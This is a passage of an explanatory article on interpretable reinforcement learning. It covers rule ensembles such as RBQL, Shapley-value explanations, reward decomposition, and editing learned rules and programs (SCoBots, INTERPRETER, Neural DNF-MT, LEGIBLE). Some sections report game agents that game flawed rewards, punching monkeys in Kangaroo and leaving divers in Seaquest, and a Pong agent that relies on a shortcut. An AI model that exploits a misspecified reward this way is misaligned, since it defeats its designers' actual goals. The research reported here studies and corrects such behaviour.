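Each refit uses only the current sample. If that sample contains no enemies, it provides no evidence for the weight on `enemy_near`, and the penalty on large weights pulls that weight towards zero. The rule could then be the next one deleted. Samples therefore need to be large enough to include rare but important situations.

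RBQL finds new conditions using orthogonal gradient boosting, a method from *Orthogonal Gradient Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (Yang, Le Bodic and colleagues, 2024). Boosting adds one rule at a time, each chosen to reduce the remaining errors. The orthogonal version also takes into account that the older rules' weights can still change.

The paper's example has three data points, which could be three states with targets of −10, −6 and 5. Condition A holds in the first two states, B in the third, and C in the last two. The first rule uses A with a weight of −8, which leaves errors of −2, +2 and +5. Ordinary boosting then picks B, because a weight of 5 corrects the third state exactly, while a single weight on C would have to compromise between +2 and +5. With A and B, the predictions are −8, −8 and 5, and the mean squared error is 2.67. If A's weight can also change, C is a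 much better choice than B. The best weights are then −10.33 for A and 4.67 for C, which put every prediction about 0.33 from its target and reduce the mean squared error to 0.11.

The orthogonal method finds C by scoring each candidate condition with

$$\frac{|g_\perp^{\top} q|}{\lVert q_\perp \rVert}$$

where *q* lists the states in which the condition holds, as ones and zeros, and *g* lists the errors. The symbol ⊥ marks the part of a list that no reweighting of the existing rules could produce. By this measure, C scores 5.72 and B scores 5. The ordinary formula uses the full lists, and C loses narrowly, by 4.95 to 5.

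*Orthogonal Gradient Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* measures complexity as the number of rules plus the number of tests in them. The key-and-door values above have four rules and six tests, so their complexity is 10. On a dataset of used cars, the paper's method needed a complexity of 27 to reach the same accuracy that the best alternative reached with 46.

The paper also calls additive rules "modular", meaning that a person can interpret them one at a time. A person can see how much a rule adds by looking at that rule alone, but explaining why it adds that much requires looking at the other rules too. A's weight changed from −8 to −10.33 because another rule joined the ensemble, even though A's condition and the targets stayed the same.

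### How well ten rules per action play

Yang and colleagues tested RBQL with ten rules per action in seven small environments and averaged the results over ten runs. The environments were MountainCar, Blackjack, CliffWalk, Taxi, and Postman on grids of three sizes. In CliffWalk, the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, in Taxi it picks up and delivers a passenger, and in Postman it collects and delivers items. A2C, like PPO, is a standard neural method, and the Q-table stores a value for every state and action.

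| Environment | RBQL | Q-table | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −147.65 | −148.99 | −147.51 | −157.24 | −150.4 |
| CliffWalk | −13.00 | −13.00 | −13.00 | −14.62 | −101.31 |
| Taxi | −21.49 | 10.60 | 3.27 | none given | −64.14 |
| Blackjack | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Postman, 4 × 4 | 34.25 | 34.83 | 22.95 | −90.28 | 24.52 |
| Postman, 5 × 5 | 32.51 | 35.75 | 33.84 | 15.79 | −58.11 |
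| Postman, 7 × 7 | 28.60 | 28.23 | 27.26 | 2.87 | −91.58 |

(The Blackjack figures are presumably win rates.)

According to the abstract, the rules "match or exceed" DQN, A2C and PPO. That is true of A2C and PPO, but PPO does so badly in the grid games that beating it there means little. The Q-table is the most serious competitor. RBQL has the best score outright only in the largest Postman game, where it leads the Q-table by 0.37 and the Q-table's standard deviation is 4.89. In Taxi, RBQL is far behind both the Q-table and DQN.

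It's still impressive that so few rules come this close to a full table in most of the games. Yang and colleagues blame the Taxi result on the fixed number of rules. The form of the conditions may also contribute, since threshold tests can't directly compare the taxi's position with the passenger's. But Postman seems to need similar comparisons, so this can't be the full explanation.

More rules don't always help. In MountainCar, 10 rules per action gave the best average reward, while 50 gave the highest success rate. Yang and colleagues suggest that the larger ensemble reaches the flag more reliably but wastes moves.

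### Misreading a value rule

Some of Yang and colleagues' explanations of their learned rules mistake a value rule for advice. In Blackjack, one rule lowers the value of sticking by 0.538 if the dealer shows at least 9 and the player's total is between 8 and 20. They take this as a reason not to stick. But when the player has 20 without a usable ace (one that can count as 11) and the dealer shows 9, another rule adds 0.349 to the value of sticking, and a third subtracts 0.769 from the value of drawing a card. On these three rules, sticking is worth −0.189 and drawing is worth −0.769, so sticking is still better. The 0.538 reduction mostly reflects the player's worse prospects against a strong dealer, which isn't a reason to draw.

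Another rule adds 0.107 to drawing a card when the player has at most 14 and the dealer shows 3 to 7. Yang and colleagues explain that drawing is safe because the player's ace can switch from 11 to 1. This makes sense for a hand with an ace, but the rule doesn't test for an ace, and it appears with the same weight in their list for hands without one.

The largest weight in RBQL's MountainCar ensemble takes 28.2 off the value of pushing right when the car isn't moving right. This fits the policy implied by BASIL's six rules, to push in the direction of travel. But RBQL's formula has no constant term, so the rule weights must also reflect how long the episode is likely to last. A car rolling left has a long way to go whatever it does next, and each step has a reward of -1. Much of the 28.2 therefore probably reflects being in that state rather than pushing right. To find out how bad pushing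 right is, a reader has to compare its total with the totals for pushing left and doing nothing.

### Rules for choosing, a network for estimating

This difficulty largely disappears if the rules only have to choose actions. *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule ensemble as the *actor*, which selects actions, and a neural network as the *critic*, which estimates returns during training. NUDGE also pairs a rule-based actor with a neural critic, but its rules combine hand-written facts about objects.

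According to a summary on the website Papernotes, the rules predict each action's *advantage*, which is how much better it is than the policy's average in that state, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the rules only have to capture the differences between actions and not how good the state is.

However, a reader can no longer tell from the rules what return the agent expects. The rules could give the same scores in a state where the agent is about to win and in one where it will almost certainly lose. The critic's estimates differ between the two states, but they are encoded in a network's weights rather than in readable rules. So although the rules look almost the same as RBQL's, they make only the policy readable, not the value estimate.

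The abstract of *Neural+Symbolic Approaches* reports that the method matches or exceeds representative methods in seven environments. Papernotes lists more mixed scores. The rules score highest in MountainCar and two building-control tasks, but in Postman they score 27.14 against 34.67 for Rainbow, a stronger variant of DQN.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Many agents are neural networks, whose values aren't written as a list of rules. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) explains such agents by dividing credit among the features of the current state. A feature is one piece of information about the state, such as a fact or a sensor reading.

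The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. If features are revealed one at a time, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the result when it is revealed, taken over every possible order. In the key-and-door example, assume for simplicity that a feature counts as false until it is revealed. Revealing the enemy raises jump's lead by 11 in any order. The −4 appears only after both `has_key` and `door_right` are revealed, so each of them gets −2.

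Beechey and colleagues show that "the result" can mean three things. *Behaviour* is the probability that the agent takes an action. An *outcome* is what results from that behaviour, such as the return the agent actually receives. A *prediction* is an estimate of that outcome.

Their example is a self-driving car that passes two junctions. The sign at the first junction has an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second has an arrow to the left and 2 miles. The car follows the arrows. Each turn costs 1 and reaching the destination pays 10, without discounting, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would lead to an equally short route, but turning right at the second would take the car off the map. The arrow and the distance get equal credit in every case:

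| | First junction, credit for each | Second junction, credit for each |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (the turn it takes) | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome (the return it gets) | 0 | +2.5 |
| Prediction (the estimated return) | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The method assumes that without the sign the car would turn each way half the time, so the sign raises the probability of the chosen turn by 0.5. At the first junction this doesn't affect the return, because both turns are equally good. At the second, turning at random would give an average return of 4 instead of 9, so the two features share a credit of 5. The prediction starts at 8.5, the average over both junctions. The first sign lowers it to 8 because the destination is still far away.

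The same sign therefore gets positive, zero or negative credit depending on the question. In Tic-Tac-Toe between two perfect players, every game ends in a draw, so no square helps to predict the return, and all the prediction credits are zero. But if the opponent is about to complete a line, the opponent's two marks get the most credit for the outcome, because an agent that couldn't see them might not block the line.

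RBQL's rules describe predictions. Since the agent always picks the action with the highest predicted value, the differences between these values also explain its behaviour. The rules don't explain outcomes, which depend on what happens next in the environment.

Shapley values work with any kind of policy or estimate, but each calculation describes only one state, whereas a rule applies in every state that meets its condition. They also take a lot of computation, because an exact calculation needs a result for every subset of the features. Beechey and colleagues describe a 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper, whose 16 squares have 65,536 subsets, as being at the feasible limit.

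### Splitting a value by source of reward

Reward decomposition splits a value by the kind of reward the agent expects, not by the facts behind that expectation. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out that an ordinary action value mixes positive and negative factors into one number. If the designer divides the reward into named types and the agent learns a separate value for each, a person can see those values side by side. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) draws them as "reward bars" for types such as damage to enemies and damage to allies in a strategy game.

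*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves that the parts add up exactly:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_c w_c\, Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where *w*<sub>c</sub> is the weight of reward type *c* and *Q*<sub>c</sub> is the expected total of that type alone.

Suppose the key-and-door game takes away 10 points for touching the enemy but lets the agent continue. The values of 7 and 1 might then split like this:

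| | Jump | Right | Jump's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at the door | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Penalty for touching the enemy | −1 | −8 | +7 |
| Total | 7 | 1 | +6 |

This decomposition explains the same lead of 6 as the earlier table, but in terms of what the agent expects to gain or lose later. Jumping delays the door slightly but avoids a likely penalty. The decomposition doesn't show which feature of the state makes the penalty likely, whereas the rules show which facts about the present raise or lower the estimate. A designer could combine the two by writing each reward type's value as its own sum of rules.

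*A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) does something similar with images. For each reward type, a robot learns a map that assigns a value to every pixel of the camera image. It then adds the maps together and acts at the pixel where their sum is highest.

The equation holds only if all the parts assume the same policy π. Suppose γ is 0.9 and there are two doors, one step to the left and one step to the right, each of which gives a reward of 10 and ends the game. If the value for each door assumes that the agent will go to that door next, standing still is worth 9 + 9 = 18, while going through a door is worth only 10. The agent will stand still forever, even though both of its reward bars will be high.

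Decomposition also can't show a type of reward that the game doesn't have. In a version where touching the enemy ends the game without a penalty, the only reward is at the door, so the danger appears as a lower value for the door and the enemy has no bar.

### Learned rules for the reward

Rules can also describe the reward itself, as in "if `at_door` and `has_key`, give a reward of 10". A symbolic reward function is a readable formula or short program of this kind. A designer can write one by hand or have a program search for one, such as a formula that gives rewards more often than the original and so speeds up learning. The formula describes a goal and does not predict future reward. An agent that has trained on it for a minute and one that has trained for a week have the same reward rule but probably very different values and policies.

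If the program instead infers a formula from an agent's behaviour, many formulas will fit equally well, just as R3 fitted both a reward for reaching the door and one for reaching the right-hand edge of the level. A short formula that fits is therefore only a hypothesis about the agent's goal.

### Facts that always occur together

Suppose the training levels contain enemies only on bridges, and every bridge has one. The facts `enemy_near` and `on_bridge` are then always true together or false together. These three formulas give identical values in every training state:

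- Q(jump) = 2 + 5 [`enemy_near`]
- Q(jump) = 2 + 5 [`on_bridge`]
- Q(jump) = 2 + 8 [`enemy_near`] − 3 [`on_bridge`]

When an enemy appears away from a bridge, the rules give 7, 2 and 10. If the rule about going right also uses `on_bridge` in place of `enemy_near`, an agent that has the key and sees the door to its right will value going right at 7 and jumping at 2, so it will walk into the enemy.

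If an ensemble contained both facts, the penalty on large weights would split the 5 roughly equally between them, and a reader might notice the overlap. Orthogonal gradient boosting avoids such duplicates because once it has chosen one of the two facts, the other adds nothing new and scores zero. This keeps the ensemble short, but the reader sees only one rule and cannot tell that another would have fitted just as well.

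Shapley values don't solve this either. On the car's route, the arrow and the distance always go together, so either one is enough to identify the junction. Beechey and colleagues compare a car that uses only the arrow with one that can use either. Both drive identically when the sign is complete, but they would act differently if part of it were missing. At the first junction, the arrow therefore gets all of the 0.5 credit for the turn in the arrow-only car and half of it in the other.

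A common way to fill in missing features is to average over the states the agent visits. This can give credit to a feature the agent never uses if that feature is correlated with one it does use. Drawing the missing features independently gives unused features no credit, but it may require evaluating the agent in impossible states, such as an arrow to the right with a distance of 2 miles. A more reliable remedy is to build levels where features that usually occur together appear separately, such as one with an empty bridge, and see what the agent does.

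### Expected reward, real reward and intention

Very different futures can average out to the same action value. With γ at 0.9, a value of 8.1 could mean that the agent will certainly get 10 on the third step, or that it has an 81% chance of getting 10 on the first step and nothing otherwise. A rule that adds 8.1 doesn't distinguish between them. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits the value by when the agent expects each reward, and it can forecast named events in the same way. The certain reward would appear as 8.1 at step three, and the gamble as 8.1 at step one.

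RBQL calculates its targets partly from its own earlier estimates, so errors in its forecasts can spread from one state to another. Yang and colleagues offer a convergence proof, but it treats the targets as fixed, and they change during learning. Their Taxi agent plays badly, but a reader could not tell this from the form of its rules, and it has as many rules per action as the other agents. Beechey and colleagues state that their method explains a prediction but does not measure its accuracy. A simple way to check accuracy is to start many games from states where the rules give jumping a value of 7, make the agent jump, then let it follow its policy and average the discounted returns. If the average is 3, the rules explain an inaccurate forecast. The agent may still choose well if its values for the other actions are too high by a similar amount.

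Even an accurate value isn't evidence of an intention. Yang and colleagues describe positive weights as "encouragement" and negative ones as "incitement", which makes fitted numbers sound like motives. Suppose one agent earns its reward at the door and has to jump over enemies to get there, while another earns a reward for every enemy it jumps over. Both could learn to add 5 to jumping when an enemy is near. A level with a short, safe detour around the enemies would probably distinguish the two agents, because the first would have no reason to go near an enemy.

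## Correcting an agent by editing its rules

When enemies and bridges always occur together, the rule "if `on_bridge`, jump" works just as well as "if `enemy_near`, jump". But a person who reads the first rule may wonder why a bridge would be a reason to jump, and can then correct the agent before it ever reaches an empty bridge. The procedure goes like this:

1. Read the rules and look for a condition with no obvious connection to its action.
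2. Predict what that condition will cause in an unusual situation. This agent should jump on an empty bridge and walk into an enemy on open ground.
3. Build a level that contains the situation and see whether the prediction comes true.
4. Edit the condition and leave everything else alone. Here, `on_bridge` becomes `enemy_near`.
5. Run the old and new rules in both the ordinary levels and the changed ones.

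The return in the ordinary levels will stay the same whether or not the edit was good, so the last step must also include the changed levels.

### From objects to relations to decisions

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, followed much the same procedure with Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. These agents have two layers of named concepts before the decision itself:

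1. An object extractor turns recent frames of the game into a list of objects, with each object's type, position, previous position, size and colour. OCAtari supplied this list in the main experiments.
2. Functions that people chose in advance turn the objects into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A small neural network learns from reward to choose actions using these quantities. VIPER then distils the network into a decision tree, which makes the final choice.

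In one state of Skiing, for example, the tree selects "right" because the signed horizontal distance from the player to the left flag is above 15 pixels. The tree depends on the relations more than the network does, because the network can compute differences between positions itself. Without the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine Atari games, while the networks did significantly worse in only one.

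### The shortcut in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The SCoBots tree chose its moves mainly from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the enemy's, and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game moves the enemy's paddle to follow the ball, with a short delay. Delfosse and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.996 between the vertical positions of the ball and the enemy's paddle. They suggest that the enemy's paddle was also a more reliable signal, because the ball flickers on the screen.

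If the agent was using the enemy to find the ball, it should fail when the enemy no longer indicates where the ball is. The researchers tested this in two altered games. NoEnemy hides the enemy, which keeps playing, and in LazyEnemy the enemy stops moving after it returns the ball. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100, the SCoBots scored about 107 in ordinary Pong but fell to the level of random play in NoEnemy.

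Standard neural agents that learned from the screen image also fell to the level of random play. Their importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that affect the output, had marked the player, the ball and the enemy, as one would hope. But the maps did not show that the agents needed to rely on the enemy in order to play at all.

Failure on NoEnemy is not conclusive by itself, because the agents never saw a missing enemy in training and might have failed regardless of how they used the enemy. LazyEnemy is a cleaner test because the enemy stays visible and only its movement changes. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) report in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that many policies fail this test too.

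To remove the shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the enemy from the list of objects and retrained the agent. Its average score in ordinary Pong was 17.5 out of a maximum of 21, compared with 17.2 before. With standard deviations of nearly 2, that is no real change. The new agent could also play NoEnemy, because an agent that never receives the enemy's position gets the same inputs in both games. The score in ordinary Pong is more informative because it shows that an agent can play well without seeing its opponent. The agent did so by returning steep shots that the enemy has trouble catching.

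Deleting an object is a less precise change than editing a rule, because retraining produced a new network and a new tree that could differ from the old ones in any part. The Pong version also left out colours and several relations, so comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of removing the enemy.

In Boxing, removing concepts lowered the average score from 97.1 to 69.0, below the 90.3 of the agents that learned from images. The shorter list had no speeds or previous positions, so the agent may have been unable to track how its opponent was moving. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, found a similar pattern in rules they extracted from SCoBots networks. A shorter list of concepts raised the rules' score in Pong from 4.8 to 15.0 but lowered it in Boxing from 91.2 to 67.2.

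### When the goal needs the edit

Sometimes an agent behaves badly because it has learned to maximize a flawed reward. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more reward, so the agents learned to do that instead. Further training on the same reward would probably undo any policy edit that stopped the punching. Delfosse and colleagues instead added a reward for moving towards the joey, and the retrained agents completed the level.

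In Skiing, they first added a reward based on the player's horizontal distance to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. After they added a second reward, for speed, the agent averaged −6,530, compared with −23,004 without guidance and −4,336 for a human. The flaw in the first reward appeared only after training, because the reward doesn't specify what the agent will do to earn it.

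### Changing one line of a program

Kohler and colleagues' system, INTERPRETER, distils a network into a decision tree and writes the tree as a short Python program. Each test in the program compares one number, or the difference between two numbers, with a threshold, so a single test can check whether the player is more than 5 pixels above the ball.

A simple Pong program used the enemy's height in one of its six tests. Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` in that test without retraining the program. The edited program played ordinary Pong as well as before and no longer lost performance in LazyEnemy. This edit is better evidence about the suspicious condition than the SCoBots comparison because the rest of the policy stayed the same.

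In Seaquest, the manual tells the player to retrieve as many divers as possible, but the reward encourages shooting enemies instead. The agents consequently left the divers they had collected underwater. Kohler and colleagues put one new line at the top of a 32-node program:

> if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"

The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%. However, the new line overrides the rest of the program, so whenever it applies, the agent can only go up and can't shoot, dodge sideways or fetch another diver. Saving at least one diver is also a much easier target than saving as many as possible. An agent that rescued one diver and then lost all its lives would count as a success, so it would be worth also measuring how many divers the agent saves and how long the game lasts.

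No single program of up to 64 nodes matched the network in Tennis, where the player can be on either side of the net. Kohler and colleagues extracted one 32-node program for each side and joined them with a test for which player is higher on the screen. The combination did better than a single program with 32 or 64 nodes. The two programs cannot interfere with each other because they never apply in the same state.

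Tests on the difference between two variables can make a program harder to edit. INTERPRETER also reproduced a human expert's fertiliser schedule for maize exactly. One test in its program checks whether the nitrogen figure minus the number of days since planting is below −39.5. With nitrogen at 0, the test is true once at least 40 days have passed, but with nitrogen at 27 it takes at least 67 days. Someone who lowered the threshold by 10 to delay one dose could accidentally delay another.

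### Carrying an edit back into a network

An edit to an INTERPRETER program leaves the original network unchanged. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, designed a network that people can translate into logic, edit, and translate back. It has one layer of "and" units, which build conditions from facts, and one layer of "or" units, which select an action if any of its conditions holds. Each unit calculates

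$$y = \tanh\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + \beta\right), \qquad \beta = \delta\left(\max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|\right)$$

Each input *x*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for true and −1 for false, and a positive output counts as true. The unit works as "and" when δ is 1 and as "or" when δ is −1. (The action layer uses a slightly different output function during training so that it can produce probabilities.)

The condition of R2, "`key_left` and not `has_key`", needs a weight of 6 on `key_left` and −6 on `has_key`, which makes β equal to −6. If the key is to the left and the agent doesn't have it, the sum is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6, so the condition is true. If `key_left` and `has_key` are both true, the sum is 6 − 6 − 6 = −6, so the condition is false. To delete "not `has_key`" from the rule, a program sets the second weight to 0 and recalculates β, which also becomes 0. The unit is then true exactly when the key is to the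 left.

Training alone doesn't produce such tidy weights, so extra loss terms push the weights and outputs towards clear values. A program then removes connections that don't affect behaviour and rounds the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6. Baugh and colleagues prove that the rounded network and its logic program always agree.

The editing test used Door Corridor, where the agent has to turn right, open three doors and walk to the end, which takes at least eight steps. Of 32 training runs, 26 produced an agent that could finish, and 25 of those gave a working logic program. All 25 programs finished in eight steps.

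Baugh and colleagues then changed what the agent must do to finish. In one version, it has to use its "toggle" action, which normally opens doors, on the goal square from the square in front of it. In the other, it has to toggle while standing on the goal. An ordinary network trained on the original corridor failed in both. The researchers edited a logic program for each version and carried the edits back into the network. Both edited networks finished in the fewest possible steps without retraining. This is evidence that people can adapt a policy by hand, but it doesn't test whether they can find a policy's mistakes, because the original program had no fault to correct.

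Editing the rules required working out what their facts meant, because another network had created them. In one edited program, the agent toggles if `a_3` is true, or if `a_2`, `a_3` and `a_11` are all false. A program can supply a possible definition of each fact in terms of the squares the agent sees. But the two-way translation does not cover these facts, so a person can change the rules that use `a_3` but not what makes `a_3` true.

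Rounding caused the one failure among the 26 agents that could finish. In an example from Baugh and colleagues, three conditions feed into the toggle action with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In one state, only the condition weighted 0.76 is true, and it is too weak to select the action. After rounding, all three weights are 6 and any one condition is enough, so the program selects toggling and turning right at the same time.

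Edits can't be carried back for policies that choose actions at random with set probabilities. Such policies can also produce very long programs. One for Blackjack has 37 rules for intermediate conditions and 201 statements of action probabilities, and few people would want to edit it.

### Generalizing a rule to expose a weakness

All the edits so far started with a person noticing or wanting something. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025), present a more systematic search called LEGIBLE. It uses the symmetries of a task to find places where a network failed to generalize:

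1. Run the network for 600 games and mine rules from its decisions. Some rules describe actions it takes, and others describe actions it avoids because they have the lowest value. Keep only rules with an accuracy of at least 90% that apply in at least 1% of cases.
2. Generalize each rule with symmetries that a person has specified. In Pac-Man, "don't go north if there is a wall to the north" becomes four rules, one for each direction. In a driving simulator, a rule about moving into the left lane also gives one about the right lane.
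3. Let the network play again while enforcing the general version. If the rules require exactly one action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest value among those that the rules don't forbid.
4. Compare the average return with that of the network alone. A significantly higher return is a sign of a weakness.

The rule about walls raised the return in two Pac-Man levels. Walking into a wall wastes a step. For some directions, the networks had learned to avoid this only through rules with extra conditions that had nothing to do with the wall.

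Tappler and colleagues trained five networks in each of six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. They also tried random rules of similar length and number. For each network, they then combined the rule sets that had exposed weaknesses, keeping a set only if it raised the return further. These are the averages for two of the Pac-Man levels and all the driving tasks:

| Task | Rule sets that exposed a weakness (LEGIBLE / random rules) | Return of the network | Return with combined rules | Return after twice the training, no rules |
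|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small | 13% / 1% | 1023.6 | 1268.9 | 1018.4 |
| Pac-Man, original size | 16% / 0% | 1590.5 | 2013.6 | 1552.4 |
| Highway | 5% / 14% | 41.7 | 110.4 | 68.9 |
| Highway, fast version | 12% / 20% | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
| Merging | 16% / 24% | 23.8 | 28.7 | 25.6 |
| Intersection | 12% / 0% | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Roundabout | 11% / 6% | 361.0 | 777.2 | 499.0 |

Across all 11 tasks, 5% to 16% of the rule sets exposed a weakness. The paper's text gives a range of 5% to 24%, but the 24% in its tables is for the random rules. In the fast highway task, the return roughly quadrupled. In Pac-Man, the gains ranged from about 20% to 52%, while doubling the training made little difference.

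It is less clear why the rules helped. Random rules exposed more weaknesses in three of the driving tasks, so a higher return doesn't necessarily mean the network missed a symmetry. Perhaps almost any interference helps a network that drives badly enough. The significance test used a threshold of 0.05, so a few per cent of useless rule sets could pass by chance, which makes the 5% for Highway weak evidence. A lower return is also hard to interpret, because the symmetry itself may be wrong. For instance, the left and right lanes of a real motorway are not interchangeable.

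### What an edit proves

If replacing one condition while keeping everything else the same changes the agent's behaviour, that condition matters in the edited policy. The Pong program's dependence on `Enemy.y` passes this test. For rules extracted from a neural network, the test doesn't show that the condition matters in the original network unless the same change is also made to the network.

The network might never have used the enemy at all. The ball's and enemy's heights are so closely correlated that a tree can imitate a network that follows the ball almost as well by testing the enemy's height. Fidelity in ordinary Pong would therefore hardly show which one the network uses. A direct test would be to change only the enemy's position in the network's input and check whether its action changes. Running the network in LazyEnemy would also be a good test. Delfosse and colleagues ran their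 neural agents in an altered game, so their claim about those agents doesn't depend on the tree alone.

An edit can also repair a fault that extraction introduced. With the full list of concepts in Pong, the rules that Grandien and colleagues extracted scored 4.8, while the network scored 17.4. If editing one of those rules raised their score to 10, the edit would have improved the rules, but the network probably never had the fault, since it already scored much higher.

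The rules in LEGIBLE override the network's choices, so a higher return shows that those choices could be improved. With Neural DNF-MT, editing the logic program changes the rounded network in exactly the same way, but the network before rounding may behave differently.

### Side effects

Suppose the key-and-door agent has a list that starts with "if `on_bridge`, jump", followed by R2 and R3, and someone replaces `on_bridge` with `enemy_near`. Together, the rules now involve five facts, which have 32 combinations. Editing this one condition changes what the agent does in 16 of them, none of which occurs in the training levels. In the eight with an enemy but no bridge, the agent now jumps, as intended. In the eight with a bridge but no enemy, the agent follows the rules below instead, but in four of those no rule matches, so it has no action to take.

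The old condition may have had a second use that nobody noticed. If every bridge has a gap in the middle, jumping on bridges got the agent over the gap as well as the enemy. After the edit, the agent walks onto an empty bridge and falls into the gap. Someone who tested the new rule only with enemies on open ground would see an improvement and miss this failure.

A program can list every combination in which the old and new rules choose different actions. Someone can then rule out the impossible combinations and build a test level for each of the others. With continuous readings there are too many states to list, but someone can still run the edited policy, calculate what the old one would have done at each step, and look at the states where they differ. This check covers only the states the edited agent reaches, so the starting positions should include some that it would rarely get to by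 itself.

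## Reusing and merging rules across agents and tasks

All the edits so far changed one agent in one game. Rules built from readable parts could also save work by letting an agent start a new task with parts that worked in an old one, or by letting several trained agents combine their rules in a single policy. Reuse has worked very well on logic puzzles. Merging is riskier, because a rule that works for the agent that learned it can fail when another agent's rule chooses the next action.

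### Code fragments

The policy for the corridor lamp with ten switches needed 512 rules with ordinary conditions. "Exclusive or" (XOR) is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A chain of XORs through all ten switches is true when an odd number are up, so one rule with this chain as its condition can replace all 512.

XCS can build such expressions with code fragments. A code fragment is a small tree with inputs at the bottom and functions such as "and", "or", "not" and XOR above them. The original version allowed two levels of functions, so a fragment could use at most four inputs, but an earlier fragment can replace an input. A new fragment that joins four older ones, each with four switches, covers sixteen switches.

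Iqbal, Browne and Zhang, in *Reusing Building Blocks of Extracted Knowledge to Solve Complex, Large-Scale Boolean Problems*, replaced the string of 0, 1 and # in each XCS condition with a list of code fragments. One of their tests was the Multiplexer, a puzzle in which the first few bits of a string give the position of the answer among the remaining bits. In the 6-bit version, two bits are the address and four are data. For the string 100010, the address is 10, or 2 in decimal, and data bit 2 (counting from 0) is 1, so the answer is 1. Three address bits can point to eight data bits, so the next size is 11 bits, followed by 20, 37, 70 and 135.

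Iqbal and colleagues started with small Multiplexers and passed the fittest fragments on to larger ones, until the system solved the 135-bit version, which has about 4 × 10<sup>40</sup> possible strings. Reuse reduced the number of training examples needed for large Multiplexers but took more time overall, because the system had to learn the smaller ones first. *Developing the Capability to Scale and Reuse Learned Knowledge and Functionality* points out that the chains of fragments also grow intractably long as the problem gets larger, which makes them harder to read.

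Some of that length is useless. In an early version of XOF, a later system, a fragment's score was the fitness of the best rule containing it, divided by the number of fragments in that rule. Suppose a rule with a fitness of 0.8 has two fragments, A and B, so each scores 0.4. If the system joins them into one fragment, "A and B", the rule still matches the same states, but the new fragment scores 0.8. The search therefore favours joining fragments even when the result is no more general.

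In *Constructing Complexity-efficient Features in XCS with Tree-based Rule Conditions*, Nguyen, Browne and Zhang (2020) instead divided by the number of inputs in the rule. If A and B have two inputs each, then A, B and "A and B" all score 0.2, so gluing them together doesn't raise the score. They tested this on 18-bit puzzles made of six groups of three bits, where the system has to work out whether each group has an even number of ones and then solve a second puzzle with the six results. When the second puzzle was whether most of the results were ones, only the versions with the new score reached 100% accuracy. The search was still not fully reliable. On a puzzle about whether 11 bits contain an even number of ones, one or two runs in 30 stayed at 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

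### Learning in layers

A larger version of the same puzzle isn't always the best source of building blocks. Alvarez, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *A Layered Learning Approach to Scaling in Learning Classifier Systems*, broke each puzzle into simpler problems and trained their system, XCSCF\*, on them in order. Once it has solved one problem, it can use the whole solution as a function in the next. For the Multiplexer, the solution goes through these steps:

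1. Find the number of address bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of the string's length, rounded down. For 100010, the length is 6 and the result is 2.
2. Take that many bits from the front of the string, which gives 10.
3. Convert them to a decimal number, which gives 2.
4. Add the number of address bits to get the position in the full string, which gives 4.
5. Return the bit at that position, counting from 0, which gives 1.

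The final policy for the Multiplexer is a single rule. Its condition holds for every string, and its action is a formula that calls these functions. It's closer to a short program than to the rules in the key-and-door game, but a person can read it one function at a time. (The output of an earlier version took two days' work to interpret.) Alvarez and colleagues then tested the final solutions on much longer strings without any further training:

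| Puzzle | What the answer depends on | Bits in training | Bits in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplexer | The data bit at the given address | 3 to 20 | 1034 and 8205 | 100% |
| Carry-one | Whether adding the two halves as binary numbers carries a 1 out of the top place | 2 to 12 | 100 and 200 | 100% |
| Even-parity | Whether the number of ones is even | 1 to 11 | 50 and 100 | 100% |
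| Majority-on | Whether more than half the bits are ones | 1 to 7 | 50 and 105 | 100% |

No one can test all 2<sup>8205</sup> strings of the longest Multiplexer, so the accuracy comes from a tiny sample. The formula is better evidence than the sample, because a reader can check that the five steps are right for every size.

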